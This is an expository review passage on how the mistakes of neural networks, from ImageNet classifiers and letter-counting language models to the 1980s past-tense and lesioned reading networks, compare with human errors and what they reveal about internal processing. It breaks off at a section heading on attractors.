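# Human-Like and Uninterpretable Errors in Neural Networks, and What They Reveal About Internal Processing

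## What a network's mistakes can show about how it works

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows. Researchers can look for that rule by examining the inside of the network or by studying its behaviour. When they study behaviour, mistakes are often more useful than successes, but it is also easy to read too much into them.

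Some mistakes look much stranger than others. An image classifier may take a Siberian husky for an Alaskan malamute, another thick-furred sled dog. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to train and test classifiers, has separate labels for the two breeds, which *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) groups as "husky". Many people would confuse them too. A classifier may also label a square of coloured television static "armadillo". *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) uses this example to show how odd such errors can be. Large language models for a long time kept answering "two" when users asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry".

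The husky mistake is a human-like error, one that people also make. The other two are non-human errors, which people would rarely make. Whether an error is strange is a separate question from whether anyone can explain it. The miscounted letter has a fairly good explanation, given below, but the static looks at first like an uninterpretable error, one for which nobody has found a description that a person can follow and use to predict further cases.

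### How a classifier arrives at a label

A photograph enters a classifier as a grid of numbers, three for the colour of each pixel. The grid passes through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer before, using the weights, and passes on a new set. Some of these intermediate numbers rise when the image has a particular property, such as an edge at a certain angle or a patch of fur. A property that the network represents and uses in this way is a feature. The last layer combines the features into one score per label, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score for label i, its probability is

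p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_n)).

The probabilities always add up to one over a list of labels that the designers fixed before training. The standard ImageNet list has 1,000 labels and no option for "nothing here", so the network has to choose one of them whatever the picture contains. Softmax computes the probabilities from the differences between the labels' scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. If 999 labels tie, the remaining one reaches 99% once its score is about 11.5 above theirs. High confidence in "armadillo" therefore means that armadillo scores far above the other labels on the network's own features, which can happen even when the picture doesn't resemble an armadillo in any ordinary sense.

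Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made their static with a search that repeatedly altered random pixels and kept the versions that raised a network's score for some label. The search passed 99% confidence for 45 labels but never reached high confidence for most. Zhou and Firestone note that applying softmax to a crowd's guesses, counted as votes, could also produce very high confidence.

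The following sections discuss several network designs. A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole image and combines the local patterns they detect into larger ones. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses attention, a mechanism also found in language models, to give each patch information from all the others. Vision-language models connect pictures with text. CLIP, an early one from OpenAI, learned to match images to captions, so a user can write the candidate labels in words. Other vision-language models take a picture and a question and write a reply, so they are not forced to choose from a set of labels unless the test lists options.

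### How a language model arrives at a word

*From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes how a language model generates text. The model's software first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of typically 50,000 to 200,000. Each token becomes a list of numbers, called its embedding. In every layer, an attention step updates each token's numbers with information from other tokens, weighted by relevance, so "bank" ends up with different numbers after "river" than after "money". At the end, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

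Language models don't receive words as letters, which may explain why they miscount them. GPT-4's vocabulary splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", and a capital letter or a bracket in front can change the split. The model has to learn the spelling of each piece indirectly from its training text. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) tested this explanation in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* by training pairs of small models on identical data, adding spelling information to the embeddings of one model in each pair. When asked how many times "r" appears in "strawberry", their largest ordinary model answered 2 and its partner answered 3. Accuracy on a larger set of letter-counting questions rose from 12.6% to 27.4%, though neither model could spell a word backwards. The improvement supports the explanation, but the model with spelling information still got nearly three in four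 of the counting questions wrong, so the explanation seems incomplete.

Many newer models answer the famous question correctly, but Rabe and colleagues found that recent ones still failed on small variants of it. The weakness also persists in mid-sized models. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight freely downloadable models on counting the characters in a word. Without step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% for English words that form a single token to 46.2% for words of six tokens or more; with reasoning, it fell from 100% to 75%. Longer words take more tokens, so length could explain part of the drop. The paper's random letter strings provide a better control because they match the English words in length but break into smaller tokens, which hide fewer letters. Across all tasks and settings, 25 of 197 comparisons between English and random strings showed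 a reliable difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. A person would hardly find gibberish easier than a word, so the direction of the difference is evidence about how the models process text.

### Why a correct answer says so little

If two systems answer every question correctly, their answers cannot show whether they work differently. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) relays an example from Rosa Cao of Stanford in which two students pass the same exam, one by understanding the material and the other by cheating. Their marks do not show which student cheated, but a wrong answer copied from the cheat's source might.

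Models can also reach the same imperfect score in different ways. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested small open models from three families on letter counting. They did little better than guessing, with accuracies near the 33% expected from random answers. Gemma and Qwen models overwhelmingly answered "1", whatever the word, while LLaMA models spread their answers almost evenly over the possible counts. Both patterns score about a third on a test where one, two and three are equally common. Only the errors show that the patterns differ and that neither involves counting.

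The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe a system that processes information. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a cash register. At the level of the task, which Marr called "computational", the register adds. At the level of the algorithm, it might hold numbers in decimal form, add the last digits first and carry. At the level of implementation, gears or silicon chips carry out those steps. Someone can correctly describe a system at one level without knowing how it works at the next.

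Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, proposed that machine learning researchers adopt this scheme of levels because they often talk past each other. As *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out, Hamrick and Mohamed applied the levels to the process of learning, where "the algorithm" is the training method. In a trained network, the algorithm is instead the procedure its weights carry out. A useful description of that procedure must specify what the intermediate numbers represent, because "multiply these numbers by those weights" is true of every network and explains nothing.

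Most arguments from mistakes concern this middle level, for example that a network relies on texture or background, or that it guesses "1". *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) examined sixty images that one convolutional network had labelled as Siberian huskies. The average probability was 0.377 for husky and 0.203 for malamute. After the experimenters pasted a person into the lower right corner of each image, both averages were 0.265. A different edit, made for comparison, changed the original averages only slightly, to 0.342 and 0.189. Someone who knows dogs would not reconsider the breed because a person was in the picture. The experiment therefore shows that a mistake can be human-like at the level of the task even though the procedure behind it is not. It does not establish how many of the network's real confusions between the breeds are caused by people in the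 picture.

### From shared mistakes to a shared method

Much of this research compares two systems, often a network and a person, by testing whether they fail on the same inputs. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) argue in *Beyond accuracy* that if two systems use the same strategy, meaning the same algorithm, the same individual items should be hard for both. Error consistency measures whether their errors overlap more than their accuracies alone would predict. If the errors don't, the systems are not using the same strategy.

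Two systems can make the same errors without using the same strategy. Quicksort and Mergesort, two standard procedures for putting a list in order, go through different steps but always produce the same output, so comparing their outputs cannot distinguish them. Shared errors are thus a necessary but not sufficient condition for a shared strategy. In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) classify inferring a shared strategy from matching behaviour as the fallacy of affirming the consequent. The premise that a model will match people's behaviour if it does what they do does not imply that a model with matching behaviour does what they do. They give the example of two clocks with identical faces, one run by clockwork and the other by a chip. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises the same objection to claims about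 Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments.

An invented example shows how this happens with mistakes. Two programs sort crockery into cups and bowls. Program A labels an item a cup if it has a handle, and Program B does so if the item is taller than it is wide.

| Object | Program A (handle) | Program B (height) |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee mug | cup, right | cup, right |
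| Cereal bowl | bowl, right | bowl, right |
| Low tea cup without a handle | bowl, wrong | bowl, wrong |
| Low soup bowl with a handle | cup, wrong | bowl, right |
| Wide cappuccino cup with a handle | cup, right | bowl, wrong |

Both programs score three out of five. Someone who tested only the first three objects would see the programs give the same answers, including the same mistake on the tea cup, and might well conclude that they work alike. The last two objects reveal the difference because the two rules predict different answers for them. Testing more mugs and cereal bowls would not have revealed it.

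Inferring that a network and a person process images differently because their errors differ requires some allowance for noise. People presumably recognise objects in much the same way, yet Geirhos and colleagues found that the overlap between people's errors on the same pictures is well short of complete. Some of their errors come from lapses in attention and guessing. The fair benchmark for the overlap between a network's errors and a person's is therefore the overlap between two people's errors.

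It would be fair to object that scientists rarely deal in proofs, and that a match can be good evidence without being conclusive. Guest and Martin themselves do not recommend deductive rules for inductive problems. In terms of probability, shared errors multiply the odds in favour of a shared strategy by the ratio

P(shared errors | same strategy) / P(shared errors | different strategies).

Suppose two systems are 80% likely to share certain errors if they use the same strategy. If they are only 10% likely to share them otherwise, seeing those errors raises the odds of a common strategy eightfold, but if they are 70% likely to share them otherwise, the odds hardly change. The inference therefore depends largely on how easily systems that work differently could make the same mistakes, and the evidence suggests that this is often quite easy.

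Some images are simply hard. *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) compared eleven very different image models, including convolutional networks, a vision transformer and CLIP. All or nearly all of them got the same 46.0% of ImageNet's test images right and the same 11.5% wrong. With those images removed, agreement between models dropped sharply, often almost to chance. Removing images on which the models agree is bound to lower agreement somewhat, but any two models could still have agreed on the rest. People asked to pick which of two images the networks would find harder were right 81% of the time, so a person and a network might also fail on the same image just because it is dark or cluttered.

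Training data can cause several systems to make the same mistake. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), ImageNet's labels for weasels, minks, polecats and ferrets are often wrong in both the training and test images. Networks trained on those labels can learn to confuse the animals, and a network that identifies an animal correctly may still be marked wrong. Something similar may happen with text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The paper lists overlapping training text, similar fine-tuning on human ratings and similar architecture as possible explanations, but the correlation alone is not enough to distinguish between them.

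The format of a test also affects how often models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two language models both missed a four-option question, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. But the 33% baseline is too low if one wrong option is more tempting than the others. If that option attracts 70% of all wrong answers and the other two attract 15% each, two models that err independently will choose the same wrong option 53.5% of the time. Such tempting options seem to be common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

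Agreement between people and networks is open to the same doubt. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* examined why people sometimes choose the label that a network gives to a picture designed to fool it. Much of the agreement came from educated guesses, with people picking a label from a short list because it fitted some superficial property of the image, such as its colour. When the experimenters controlled for factors including the choice of images and the alternatives on the list, agreement fell to near chance.

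## How mistakes are sorted into kinds

To judge whether a network's mistake is human-like, we first have to establish that it is a mistake, which has turned out to be hard on ImageNet. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a large vision transformer made on about 20,000 test photographs. A panel of five people compared the network's answers with the pictures and the accepted labels, and debated the cases on which they disagreed. In one case, the network had answered "taxi cab" for a picture of a yellow car with no other obvious sign of being a taxi. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis and found the same model of car, which showed that the network was right.

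The panel threw out 298 of the 676 because the answer was correct, the case was unclear or the label was faulty. Of a second model's answers, 198 had not been reviewed before, and 92 of these were thrown out for the same reasons. For the earlier *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), people sorted supposed mistakes into clear mistakes, correct answers and undecidable cases, and they also accepted a significant fraction as correct. This kind of review is biased because reviewers only look at pictures on which the network and the label disagree. They miss cases where the network repeats a wrong label, so the corrections mostly raise its score.

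The panel rated about 40% of the remaining 378 mistakes as "major", meaning that a person who understands the labels would find the answer obviously wrong. Vasudevan and colleagues also describe these as errors that most people would probably not make. That is a slightly different claim, because the panel saw the network's answer next to the accepted label, and spotting a wrong answer is easier than avoiding one. On 1,000 pictures that human experts had also labelled, the network scored 97.8% and the best expert 97.4%, so a network can apparently be slightly more accurate than an expert and still give answers that the expert would find obviously wrong.

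### Answers that are neither right nor wrong

People call an answer "neither right nor wrong" for different reasons. Sometimes no label is correct. No ImageNet label fits the square of coloured static, so whatever the network answers, it has not failed to recognise anything. In milder cases, the most prominent thing in the picture has no label. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* includes a photograph of two butterflyfish, which have no label of their own. The official label is "coral reef", which describes the background, and the network answered "rock beauty", a similar fish that does have a label.

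In other cases the labels are at fault. ImageNet labels a picture of a bee-fly, which is a fly, as "bee", so the answer "fly" counts as an error. "Tusker" means any animal with tusks, so it overlaps heavily with the two elephant labels. A photograph of an ox with a barn and a fence is labeled only "ox", although "barn" and "fence" are labels too. Vasudevan and colleagues found 797 test photographs with an exact copy in the training set, and every copy had a different label. Most showed classes that are hard to tell apart, such as similar dog breeds, or things that fit several labels. Some boundaries between labels are vague, as with the unbaked bagel that gave their paper its title.

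An answer can also follow a real pattern that people do not use. *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition* (Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, 2025) cites research on breast cancer screening in which networks used features that radiologists often ignore, outside the areas that the radiologists found suspicious. If such a feature still predicts cancer in scans from elsewhere, it is a discovery rather than a quirk of the training scans. In the ImageNet review, the network answered "dishwasher" for a picture without one. Vasudevan and colleagues looked up the ten training pictures that were most similar by the network's own measure, and eight showed cluttered dishes with the dishwasher out of view, so the wrong answer fit a pattern in the training photographs.

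### Distance between the labels

After defensible answers are excluded, the easiest way to sort the remaining errors is by the distance between the wrong label and the right one. ImageNet takes its labels from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree from general to specific. Two labels directly under the same heading are at distance 1, and two that share only a grandparent are at distance 2. Vasudevan and colleagues compared this measure with their own judgments. They had classed 80.9% of the errors at distance 1 as "fine-grained", meaning a confusion between similar kinds of thing, and 54.3% of those at distance 3. The tree is therefore a rough guide at best. For example, it puts "goblet" and "vase" at distance 4, but Vasudevan and colleagues considered that confusion fine-grained too.

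*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* replaced the tree with 161 hand-made groups of labels that an untrained person could reasonably confuse. A program then checked each error from 962 models against a list of explanations, from the mildest to the most serious, and stopped at the first that fitted. Confusions within a group accounted for up to 88% of the errors on living things and up to 50% of those on man-made objects, after allowing for pictures with several valid labels. Errors that fitted no explanation counted as "model failures", and their share fell as accuracy rose.

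That trend is encouraging, but an error within a group counts as "explained" even if the network made it for an odd reason, such as the person pasted into the husky pictures. An error with a good cause that is missing from the list still counts as a failure. The groups also rest on the researchers' opinion of what people could confuse, and no people took the test.

### "Non-human errors" in cats and dogs

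Ricardo Baeza-Yates and Marina Estévez-Almenzar proposed a more direct criterion in 2022: an error is "non-human" if the machine makes it and a person does not. Estévez Almenzar (2025), in *Human Reliance on Decision Support Systems in High-Risk Scenarios*, writes this out for a yes-or-no question. Let S be the items whose correct answer is yes, T the items to which the machine answers yes, and E the items to which the person answers yes. With a small c for "not in this set", the non-human errors are

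M = (T ∩ Eᶜ ∩ Sᶜ) ∪ (Tᶜ ∩ E ∩ S).

The left half contains the items to which only the machine wrongly answers yes, and the right half contains those to which only the machine wrongly answers no. The practical reason for singling out these errors is that people are used to human errors and can prepare for them, but may be unprepared for an error that no person would make.

The definition requires a person's answer for every item, but the first application didn't use human answers. Instead, it used photographs of 37 pet breeds, 12 of cats and 25 of dogs, and counted any confusion between a cat and a dog as non-human. A network with 93% accuracy made 241 errors, only 8 of which confused a cat with a dog. In one of these, the network labelled a Chihuahua an Abyssinian cat with 46% confidence.

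Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, used this rule in a larger test. They trained a different network on the same pet dataset and tested it on 18,500 photographs from the web, 500 per breed. The network made 4,280 errors.

| Animal in the picture | Wrong breed, same species ("human-like") | Breed of the other species ("non-human") |
|---|---|---|
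| Cat (6,000 pictures) | 650 | 848 |
| Dog (12,500 pictures) | 1,787 | 995 |
| Total | 2,437 | 1,843 |

By this count, 43% of the errors were non-human, up from 3% in the earlier test. The network was different and the pictures were probably harder, but the jump is still oddly large. When the network got a dog wrong, it named a cat breed 36% of the time. Random picks among the 36 wrong breeds, 12 of which are cats, would name a cat 33% of the time. It is strange that species has so little effect on the errors of a network that gets 77% of breeds right. Some of the web photographs may have been mislabeled or shown both animals, in which case some of the 1,843 errors belong with ImageNet's label errors.

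The rule can also misclassify mistakes in both directions. A network's mistake would count as non-human if it took a blurred cat for a dog, although a person may well do the same. Mistaking a Chihuahua for a Saint Bernard would count as human-like because both are dogs. Estévez Almenzar concedes that some confusions within a species may be non-human too, and therefore treats the number of cat-dog confusions as a lower bound on non-human mistakes. But that number can also be too high, because it can include mistakes a person would make, such as the one with the blurred cat.

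Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates use the distinction to correct errors automatically. A second program estimates from the probabilities that the network gave to all the labels whether the network's answer is wrong. If so, a third program estimates from the same probabilities whether the network confused a cat with a dog. If both estimates are positive, the system switches to the most probable breed of the other species. Otherwise it keeps the original answer. About four in ten of the answers that the pet version flagged as wrong were actually right, but the system still reduced cat-dog confusions from 1,843 to 1,702 and increased the number of correct answers by 143.

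They tried the same method on medical images, counting an error as non-human if it confused benign with malignant. For skin lesions, such errors fell by 34%, from 220 to 145, but the whole improvement came from fewer false alarms. Benign lesions that the system called malignant fell from 153 to 75, while malignant lesions that it called benign rose from 67 to 70. On prostate tissue, missed cancers did fall, from 136 to 115.

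Doctors also mistake malignant lesions for benign ones. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates acknowledge that people may make some of these "non-human" errors, but argue that the method still works because it targets harmful errors. That is a reasonable aim for a safety tool, but it changes the meaning of the category. A missed melanoma is harmful whether a doctor or a network misses it, and the harm doesn't show how the network reached its answer. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates also list as a limitation that sorting errors by outcome cannot capture differences in how people and models decide, such as whether they rely on texture or shape.

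### Putting the same faces to people and networks

The face-recognition comparison by Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues did collect people's answers. Two networks judged whether each of 5,460 pairs of photographs showed the same person. For 363 pairs, at least one network was wrong. In 126 of these it matched two different people, and in the other 237 it failed to match two pictures of one person. The researchers showed all 363 pairs to people online, along with 180 pairs both networks had got right. Three people judged each pair on a five-step scale from "No" to "Yes", and their average answer counted as the human verdict.

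On the 126 false matches, the human verdict was wrong only 6 times, so Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues call false matches "non-human-like" errors. People missed matches more often, wrongly separating about 30% of the pairs that showed one person. Most of these were pairs on which the networks had also failed, and people did worse when both networks had failed than when only one had. This is much better evidence than the cat-dog rule provides, because it comes from testing people.

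It is less clear what the result shows about the networks' internal processing. Each network computes a similarity score and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches and more missed ones. An operator could therefore make a network's errors look more human by changing the threshold, without changing how the network represents faces.

"A person" is also a vague standard, because whether an error is one that people make can depend heavily on which people the researchers ask. On the pairs that the networks got wrong, the human judges agreed with one another no more than chance would predict. White participants had an error rate of 10% on pairs of white faces and 45% on pairs of Black faces, while Black participants had error rates of 55% on pairs of white faces and 4% on pairs of Black faces.

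In a 2026 lecture, *The Limitations of Data, ML & Us*, Baeza-Yates gives a different reply to the objection that people make similar mistakes. He accepts that they do but argues that human errors are noisy while AI errors are systematic. The face study suggests that this contrast is too sharp, because people's errors were concentrated on particular pairs and the differences between groups of participants do not look like noise.

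### Anticipating an error and finding a rule for it

Errors can also be sorted by whether people can predict them. This can mean predicting which items a system will get wrong, or which wrong answer it will give. The face study predicted only which items were likely to be wrong. Errors were more likely when a pair's similarity score was near the middle of the range or when the two networks disagreed. The researchers estimated that sending such pairs to people first could raise accuracy by about 3 percentage points, from 93.5%, with only a tenth of the full human review. Reviewers can use these warning signs without knowing why a pair is difficult for the networks. Experiments described later test whether people can predict the wrong answer a system will give.

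A stricter test is whether someone can state a rule that reproduces the errors. "Answer 1 whatever the word" does this for most of the letter-counting errors of the small Gemma and Qwen models, and researchers have tried to recover more elaborate rules from wrong answers to visual puzzles. For photographs, the available descriptions are usually looser. Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-X*, had trained annotators compare each of ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures with three typical pictures of the same class. The annotators marked which of sixteen factors set the picture apart, such as pose, lighting or an object in the way. The researchers then calculated, for each factor,

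error ratio = (error rate on pictures with that factor) / (error rate on all pictures).

A ratio of 2 means a model fails twice as often as usual on such pictures. The factors most associated with mistakes across about 2,200 models were unusual texture, an unusual subtype of the class, and objects blocking the view. These factors help predict which pictures a network is likely to get wrong, but not which wrong answer it will give. Part of the pattern may come from ImageNet's original labels, which were less accurate for the factors on which the models did badly.

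A single mistake can fall into different kinds under these criteria. One picture in the review by Vasudevan and colleagues is labeled "syringe" but also shows a chinchilla, a small furry rodent that is not on ImageNet's list of labels. The network predicted "hamster".

| Criterion | Verdict on "hamster" |
|---|---|
| Distance between the labels | A serious error, since a syringe and a hamster are far apart |
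| Whether people fail on the same item | Unclear: someone naming the animal might say "hamster", but someone choosing between "hamster" and "syringe" would probably choose correctly |
| Whether people can anticipate it | Probably, if they know that the list has no chinchilla |
| Whether a rule reproduces it | Roughly: name the most prominent thing with the closest label on the list |

The judgments about people are guesses, because the review did not test ordinary people on the picture. The panel itself classified the answer by resemblance, as a fine-grained error, and noted that the animal was outside the vocabulary.

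### Whether people make an error and whether anyone understands it

Researchers often treat these two questions as one, although all four combinations of answers occur. Baeza-Yates, on one slide, uses "unknown failure modes" as another name for non-human errors. In the automated ImageNet classification, an error counts as explained if a person might have made it.

Some human-like errors have a known source. A network that confuses weasels with ferrets because ImageNet's labels do so is copying a human mistake.

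Other human-like errors remain unexplained. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues found that people and face-recognition networks failed to match many of the same pairs of photographs, but they did not isolate the reason. Lighting, pose or a change in age could be responsible, and people and networks might have failed for different reasons.

The miscounted letters in "strawberry" are a non-human error with a fairly well understood cause, since the model receives tokens and not letters.

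People would rarely mistake a Chihuahua for an Abyssinian cat, and nobody seems to have explained why the network did. Both animals have large, upright ears, which might explain the error, but Estévez Almenzar does not report testing this. An easy test would be to cover the ears in the photograph and see whether the network still labels the dog "Abyssinian".

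## Mistakes of early networks: past tenses and damaged reading models

In the 1980s and 1990s, psychologists built small neural networks as models of the human mind and treated the networks' errors as the main evidence for or against these models. One network learned English past tenses and made both child-like mistakes and very strange ones. Another learned to get from a word's spelling to its meaning. Its builders then damaged it and compared its errors with those of people with brain injuries.

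### A network that learned the past tense

Children learning English often first use a few common past tenses, such as "went" and "came", correctly. Later they begin to say "goed" and "comed", and can also add "-ed" to an invented verb such as "rick", before gradually returning to the correct forms. Many researchers took this middle stage as strong evidence that children had learned a rule. Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, set out to show that a network could make the same mistakes without containing the rule.

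Their network turned the sound of a verb into the sound of its past tense and received no information about meaning. It had 460 input units, each connected to all 460 output units. Each unit stood for a combination of properties across three neighbouring sounds. The model split the three sounds of "came", for example, into the overlapping triples start-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-end. The middle triple switched on a unit for a vowel between two consonants that block the airflow through the mouth, and "bid" would switch on the same unit. The model represented each verb as the unordered set of units that its triples switched on.

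To produce a past tense, each output unit i added up the weights from all the active input units, giving a total net_i, and compared it with its threshold θ_i. It then switched on with probability

P(unit i is on) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(net_i − θ_i)/T)),

where T sets how random the choice is. If a unit stayed off when it should have been on, training raised the weights from the active inputs by 1 and lowered the threshold by 1. If it was wrongly on, training did the reverse. A separate decoding program turned the active output units back into a string of sounds.

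Training began with ten rounds on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. Rumelhart and McClelland then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular. For roughly the next twenty rounds, the network favoured regularised forms of the common irregular verbs over the correct ones, and then it slowly recovered.

A miniature version with eight inputs and eight outputs shows why. Seventeen of its 18 patterns followed one rule and the other was an exception, but nothing in the program distinguished rules from exceptions. The network first learned the exception together with a single regular pattern, and got about 90% of the output units right. Once training included all 18 patterns, 17 of every 18 training steps pushed the weights towards the rule, and after ten rounds the network was regularising the exception. After 40 rounds it still got the exception wrong more than half the time,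 but after 500 it nearly always got it right.

The full network also matched finer details of children's errors. Forms like "goed" were strong early in training and forms like "wented" caught up later, roughly the order the psychologist Stan Kuczaj had found in children. But throughout training, Rumelhart and McClelland only measured how strongly the network's output supported a few candidates they supplied, such as "went", "goed" and "wented". Because the only wrong candidates were mistakes like those children make, the test could not detect any other kind. They estimated that letting the model choose freely among all strings of sounds would have taken more than three years of computer time.

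They did let the network respond freely in a final test on 86 unfamiliar verbs, counting any string with a strength above 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a response. For 60 of the 72 regular verbs, the correct past tense was among the responses. The network even produced "wept" for "weep", alongside "weeped". But it also produced "membled" as well as "mailed" for "mail", and "toureder" for "tour". For six ordinary verbs, including "jump" and "soak", no string passed the threshold.

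### What "membled" revealed

Pinker and Prince (1988), in *On Language and Connectionism*, argued that these failures resulted from the model's lack of word structure, because nothing in it marks a set of features as belonging to one word. Pairs like "meet" and "met" strengthen the links that change one vowel into another, while pairs like "play" and "played" strengthen the links that add a final "d". Given "flee", the network could combine the two changes and produce "fled", which is correct, but other combinations are not English. In a simple system of rules, the vowel change and the added "d" would produce two competing forms, and the system would choose between them.

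They also argued that the model had no rule that could apply to any verb. "Add -ed to the stem" works for "soak" because "soak" is a stem, regardless of its sounds. The network had only links between particular sound features, so it could fail on an ordinary verb whose features it had not learned to handle. Because it received only sounds, it also could not give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses.

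Pinker and Prince counted 20 of the 72 regular verbs (28%) as seriously wrong. That figure overstates the problem, because in at least eight of these cases the correct form had also passed the threshold. Still, it would be very odd for an adult to hesitate between "mailed" and "membled."

It is also unclear which part of the system produced the strangest blends. The decoding program made candidate strings compete for the active features, and Pinker and Prince noted that the winners could occasionally be unpredictable. They could not tell whether a better decoder would remove "membled", or whether it would also remove useful blends like "fled". Rumelhart and McClelland had suggested adding connections among the output units to clean up bizarre responses, but had not had the chance to try it.

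The child-like errors were weaker evidence of human-like processing than they looked. The network produced forms like "ated" by blending "ate" with "eated". Pinker and Prince proposed that children instead mistake "ate" for the basic form of the verb and add "-ed" to it. If so, children should add other endings to such forms as well, and they do say "ating" and "wenting". Kuczaj had also found that errors like "ated" virtually disappeared when children heard the basic form in a phrase with "will" before having to put it in the past. These findings are fairly convincing evidence that children and the network made the same mistake in different ways.

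Another of the model's successes was not evidence for networks over rules. Children regularise some groups of irregular verbs much more often than others. The model's ranking of these groups correlated with the children's at 0.77 early in the stage when it over-regularised most, but at only 0.31 and 0.14 in the next two periods. Pinker and Prince got a correlation of 0.71 with the children's ranking just by counting how many verbs in the training list shared each vowel change. Any learner that tracks such frequencies, including one that learns rules, could produce much the same ranking.

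Even so, the model showed that one mechanism can produce both human-like and bizarre errors, without a separate malfunction to explain the bizarre ones. The same weights and procedure favoured "goed" at one point in training and later produced "wept" and "membled".

### Later networks and the same argument

Modern networks avoid some of these faults. An encoder-decoder network reads a verb's sounds in order, converts them into internal numbers, and writes out the past tense one sound at a time, so it does not have to treat a word as an unordered set of features. In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, Kirov and Cotterell (2018) found that such networks overcame most of the 1988 criticisms without simplifying the task. They also reported that the networks gave human-like answers on invented verbs.

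In *Are we there yet?*, Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019) looked more closely at the invented verbs. When they trained the same model several times, its correlation with people's answers varied from run to run. They then treated each run as one human participant and pooled the results, but an older rule-based model still fit people's answers better. This held under other training schemes and other measures of fit. A network can evidently learn the past tense well without generalising as people do. *Inflecting when there's no majority* (2020) also reports limitations of encoder-decoder networks for German plurals.

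Some of the 1988 objections apply however good the network is. A verb made from a noun takes the regular ending even if it sounds like an irregular verb, which is why a baseball player who hits a catchable fly ball "flied out". *Why No Mere Mortal Has Ever Flown Out to Center Field* (Kim, Pinker and colleagues, 1991) argued that giving a network information about meaning would not solve such cases, because speakers rely on grammatical categories such as the root of a word.

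Defenders of networks argue that if people applied an all-purpose rule, they should acquire it suddenly and use it regardless of a verb's sound or meaning. McClelland and Patterson conclude that children acquire the regular past tense gradually and that both sound and meaning affect its use, as network models predict. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut found it unclear which side had won the debate.

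### Damaging a network that reads

In the past-tense debate, researchers mostly took the finished network as it was and argued about the origin of its errors. With reading, they could change the network and watch the errors change. The disorder they wanted to explain was deep dyslexia, which some people develop after brain damage. Its defining symptom is that a person reading aloud replaces a word with one of related meaning, such as "ocean" for "river". Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, list several kinds of error that patients make:

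| Kind of error | Printed word | Spoken response |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic (similar meaning) | NIGHT | "sleep" |
| Visual (similar spelling) | SCANDAL | "sandals" |
| Mixed (similar in both) | SHIRT | "skirt" |
| Visual, then semantic | SYMPATHY | "orchestra", presumably by way of "symphony" |

The combination is puzzling because visual errors suggest a problem with recognising letters, while semantic errors suggest a problem with meanings. If these were separate injuries, many patients should have one without the other, yet almost everyone who makes semantic errors also makes visual ones. In two patients, mixed errors were also more common than expected if visual and semantic errors arose independently.

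Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice offered an explanation in 1991. They trained a network to take a word's spelling as input and produce its meaning as output. The meaning was a pattern across many units, each standing for one property, so words with similar meanings had similar patterns. The network was recurrent, meaning that activity could flow back through it and be revised repeatedly. Plaut describes the units in this kind of model as influencing one another until the network settles into a stable pattern, called an attractor. Each word the network has learned has its own attractor, and the starting patterns that end up there form its basin, as rain falling anywhere in a valley runs down to the same lake.

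Hinton and Shallice then damaged the trained network. In such experiments, researchers remove a proportion of the units in one group, or of the connections between two groups, and present the words again. Plaut and Shallice point out that this requires few assumptions about what damage does, whereas damaging a conventional program requires specific ones. Performance also declines gradually, because no single unit holds a word. Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski had earlier trained a network on 20 three-letter words, and removing single intermediate units made only 1.4% of its responses wrong. Guest and colleagues (2020) count the Hinton and Shallice study among the earliest to use damage to explain how symptoms can arise from the way a system processes information. A later section describes more precise interventions on modern networks.

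### Why attractors produce a mixture of errors

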